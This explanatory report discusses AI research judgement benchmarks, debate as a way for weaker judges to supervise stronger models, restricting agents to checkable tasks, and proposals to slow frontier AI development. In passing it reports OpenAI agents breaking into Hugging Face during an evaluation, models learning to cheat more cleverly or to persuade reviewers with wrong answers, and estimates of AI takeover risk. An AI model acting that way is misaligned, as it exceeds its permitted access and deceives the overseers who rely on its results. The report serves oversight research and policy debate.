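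Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so even the best model barely beat chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so better general ability hasn't yet brought better judgement of this kind.

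Some of the errors had an identifiable cause. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their choices when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

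The human score of 77% overstates how well people judge these proposals, because it covers only pairs on which one researcher had a clear preference after a discussion, a step the models didn't get. Before the discussions, and with less confident judgements included, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Because the experts often disagree about which proposals are good, a developer would have little to train an AI reviewer on.

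Other tests also show AI's research judgement lagging behind its ability to carry out the work. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged 194 of the results sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than whichever experiment the model had written first.

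In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI compared AI proposals with papers people published in 2026. The AI proposals were furthest behind on how likely they seemed to succeed. Researchers usually publish ideas that worked, so this comparison favours people. But the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests the models mostly found weaker directions rather than good ones people had missed.

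AI does far better where a test can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery of the user, all of which public benchmarks already measured. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

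### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that it will be easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this with 507 people and several AI judges. Each question was about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had one true and one false answer. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the judges started with a false belief.

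| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after hearing only one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group of people with a weighted vote, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped human judges, but a single judge still got more than 40% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be far too unreliable for approving a treatment plan. The results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. In groups of similar AI judges, those that started with the right answer switched more often than those that started with the wrong one, so adding judges doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

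*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results on programming and logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

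The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. There it was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. A developer can test for both problems before relying on an AI reviewer. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds added nothing, so the method takes fairly little compute. But they tested only five pairings, which is too few to establish a rule, and they didn't test work without a checkable answer.

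The difference between the two experiments probably comes from what the judge could verify. A judge who hears that a program fails on a certain input can work through that input, but Carro's judges had to decide which account of mirror life sounded more convincing.

Judges also do worse as the systems they judge get further ahead of them. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this with four games, including debate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best but that every method succeeded less often against stronger systems. People could keep each gap small by checking a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. But errors would compound, so if each of five steps worked 90% of the time, all five would work only 59% of the time.

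AI reviewers can also fail without anyone noticing. Training a model on a reviewer's verdicts rewards it for convincing the reviewer, and a persuasive wrong answer may do that as well as a right one. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models with human feedback, argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

### Only work that a computer can check

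A company that limits its agents to checkable tasks doesn't need reviewers as clever as the agents. The method that let a computer check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would also work for a model a hundred times better at mathematics. A company could also adopt this limit immediately, without waiting for its rivals or a new law.

Formal proof saves people less reading in software than in mathematics. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to read it. But the specification was about 4,900 lines long, and a person has to understand it to know what the team proved. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

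The seL4 proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years. AI can now write proofs much faster, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behavior. Most professional work has no specification. No computer can check whether a divorce settlement is fair, or whether a patient would accept the side effects of a treatment.

Limiting agents to checkable research also favours progress in AI's abilities over progress in its safety. A developer can often test a new training method on a small model, but much safety research has no such test, according to Baig and colleagues. Safety researchers have to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or work out whether a model believes what it tells them. If companies imposed this limit, AI could speed up the development of stronger models while people did much of the safety work at their old pace.

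Even when people can check an agent's result, the agent may do something unacceptable while producing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that tested whether they could carry out an attack. A test that records only success or failure doesn't show which systems an agent entered. Companies would therefore have to restrict the agents' tools and network access as well as their tasks.

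A restriction like this would probably weaken gradually. A company that kept to it would have to turn down customers who wanted contracts drafted or patients' records analysed. If rivals took those customers, managers would have reason to count more and more work as checkable, for example by treating another model's approval as a check.

### Slowing development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work can catch up. His two reasons were early signs of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* notes that he wants a slower pace, not a halt.

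Amodei's plan has three steps, as NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* describes it:

1. Companies test their models more thoroughly and let independent evaluators examine them.
2. The leading companies coordinate their pace.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. For the second step, Amodei asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which could otherwise stop rivals from agreeing to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access and said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also agreed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

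Others rejected the plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with the plan, as did President Trump, who has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. The AI researcher David Krueger wanted to go further, with an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

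Christiano made the case for slowing down in three lectures in Toronto in November. He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, and puts the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He calls these numbers subjective. He would probably slow down now, to give companies and governments time to build the security and rules they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

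The companies have done some of what they promised. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before its limited release, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was still on hold. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and by 1 December OpenAI had a stronger version of Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether either company would have moved faster without its promises.

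A milder measure is the US executive order of June 2026, which calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before their release. That could catch a model that helps criminals, but it doesn't cover how a company uses a model internally before then. For example, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of a model that Anthropic finished training in August or September, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If the government had received it 30 days before its November release, Anthropic could already have been using it for research for weeks.

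### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to pausing is that rivals won't wait. If one company paused for six months, a competitor six months behind could catch up, and the same technology would be under less careful control. This also applies to the United States and China. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to answer this objection, but they depend on agreements that don't yet exist. A pause that every leading developer joined would avoid this problem, but smaller companies and countries outside the agreement could still catch up.

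Outside assessments alone needn't shut out smaller companies, though some investors suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford. METR's assessment took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year, which a start-up could manage. Tight security for model weights, or a legal duty to keep hundreds of staff on safety work, could cost much more.

Delay would also postpone the benefits. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. If an AI takeover would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused as long as it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than one in 800. On Christiano's estimate of the risk, that is a very small reduction. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover below one in 800 would conclude that the delay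 causes more deaths than it prevents. The calculation also assumes that people use the year to make AI safer. If companies only stockpiled chips, the risk might be as high as before.

Promises to slow down are also hard to enforce, partly because outside evaluators may have little power. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data and could redact METR's report, and METR had no authority to stop anything. A promise is even weaker when nobody has said what would trigger it. In a review of the Mythos 5.2 safety tests, thezvi objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have pushed the model over its next threshold for biological risk.

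Governments have some means of enforcement. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This shows that a government can take a model off the market within days. Stopping a training run that nobody outside the company knows about would be much harder, and no international body could force companies in every country to withdraw their models.

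### A time budget

Any check takes time, and AI keeps improving while it runs. The amount of progress that happens during a check is

progress missed = length of the check × pace of progress

where a pace of 1 is the speed at which AI improved before AI began to speed up research.

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training two models in that time, one in August or September and one in September or October. An earlier model had finished in July. If each finished in the middle of its period, a new model arrived about every five and a half weeks. METR was measuring Anthropic's pace, not certifying a model, but two new models would also have finished during a safety assessment of the same length.

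Hiring more evaluators would only partly help. Two teams of the same size, starting five and a half weeks apart, could assess every new model with five people in all. But each report would still come out 11 weeks after its model, when two newer models would exist. The delay would shrink only if the work took less time. Evaluators who stayed at the company permanently would already know its data and staff, which is a good reason to want the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised.

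METR's earlier review shows a similar delay. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was stronger than any model it had released when it wrote the report.

Building a test can take even longer. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network, its hardest cyberattack test so far. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute ran the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The test still gave the institute useful evidence about Astra, but it won't distinguish between later models that also solve it.

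The table applies the formula to several kinds of check, and to the training of new human checkers.

| What people wait for | Time it takes | Progress missed at twice the old pace | Progress missed at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government access before release | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| An assessment like METR's | 11 weeks | 5 months | about 2 years |
| A test like the British one | 5 months | 10 months | about 4 years |
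| A newly trained English solicitor | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| A newly trained American surgeon | 13 years | 26 years | 130 years |

The figures for ten times the old pace assume a constant pace, which may not last. They show that training new experts can't be the main response if progress speeds up a lot, even though those experts would be the most trustworthy reviewers.

A company or regulator can also use the formula to set a speed limit. Suppose it decides that a model should never be more than six months of old-pace progress ahead of the last completed assessment. If an assessment takes 11 weeks, progress can run at no more than about 2.4 times the old pace. METR's best guess for Anthropic is about 2, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the company may already be over the limit. At ten times the old pace, the assessment would have to take no more than 18 days. If evaluators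 couldn't work that fast, the company would have to slow down or exceed the six-month limit.
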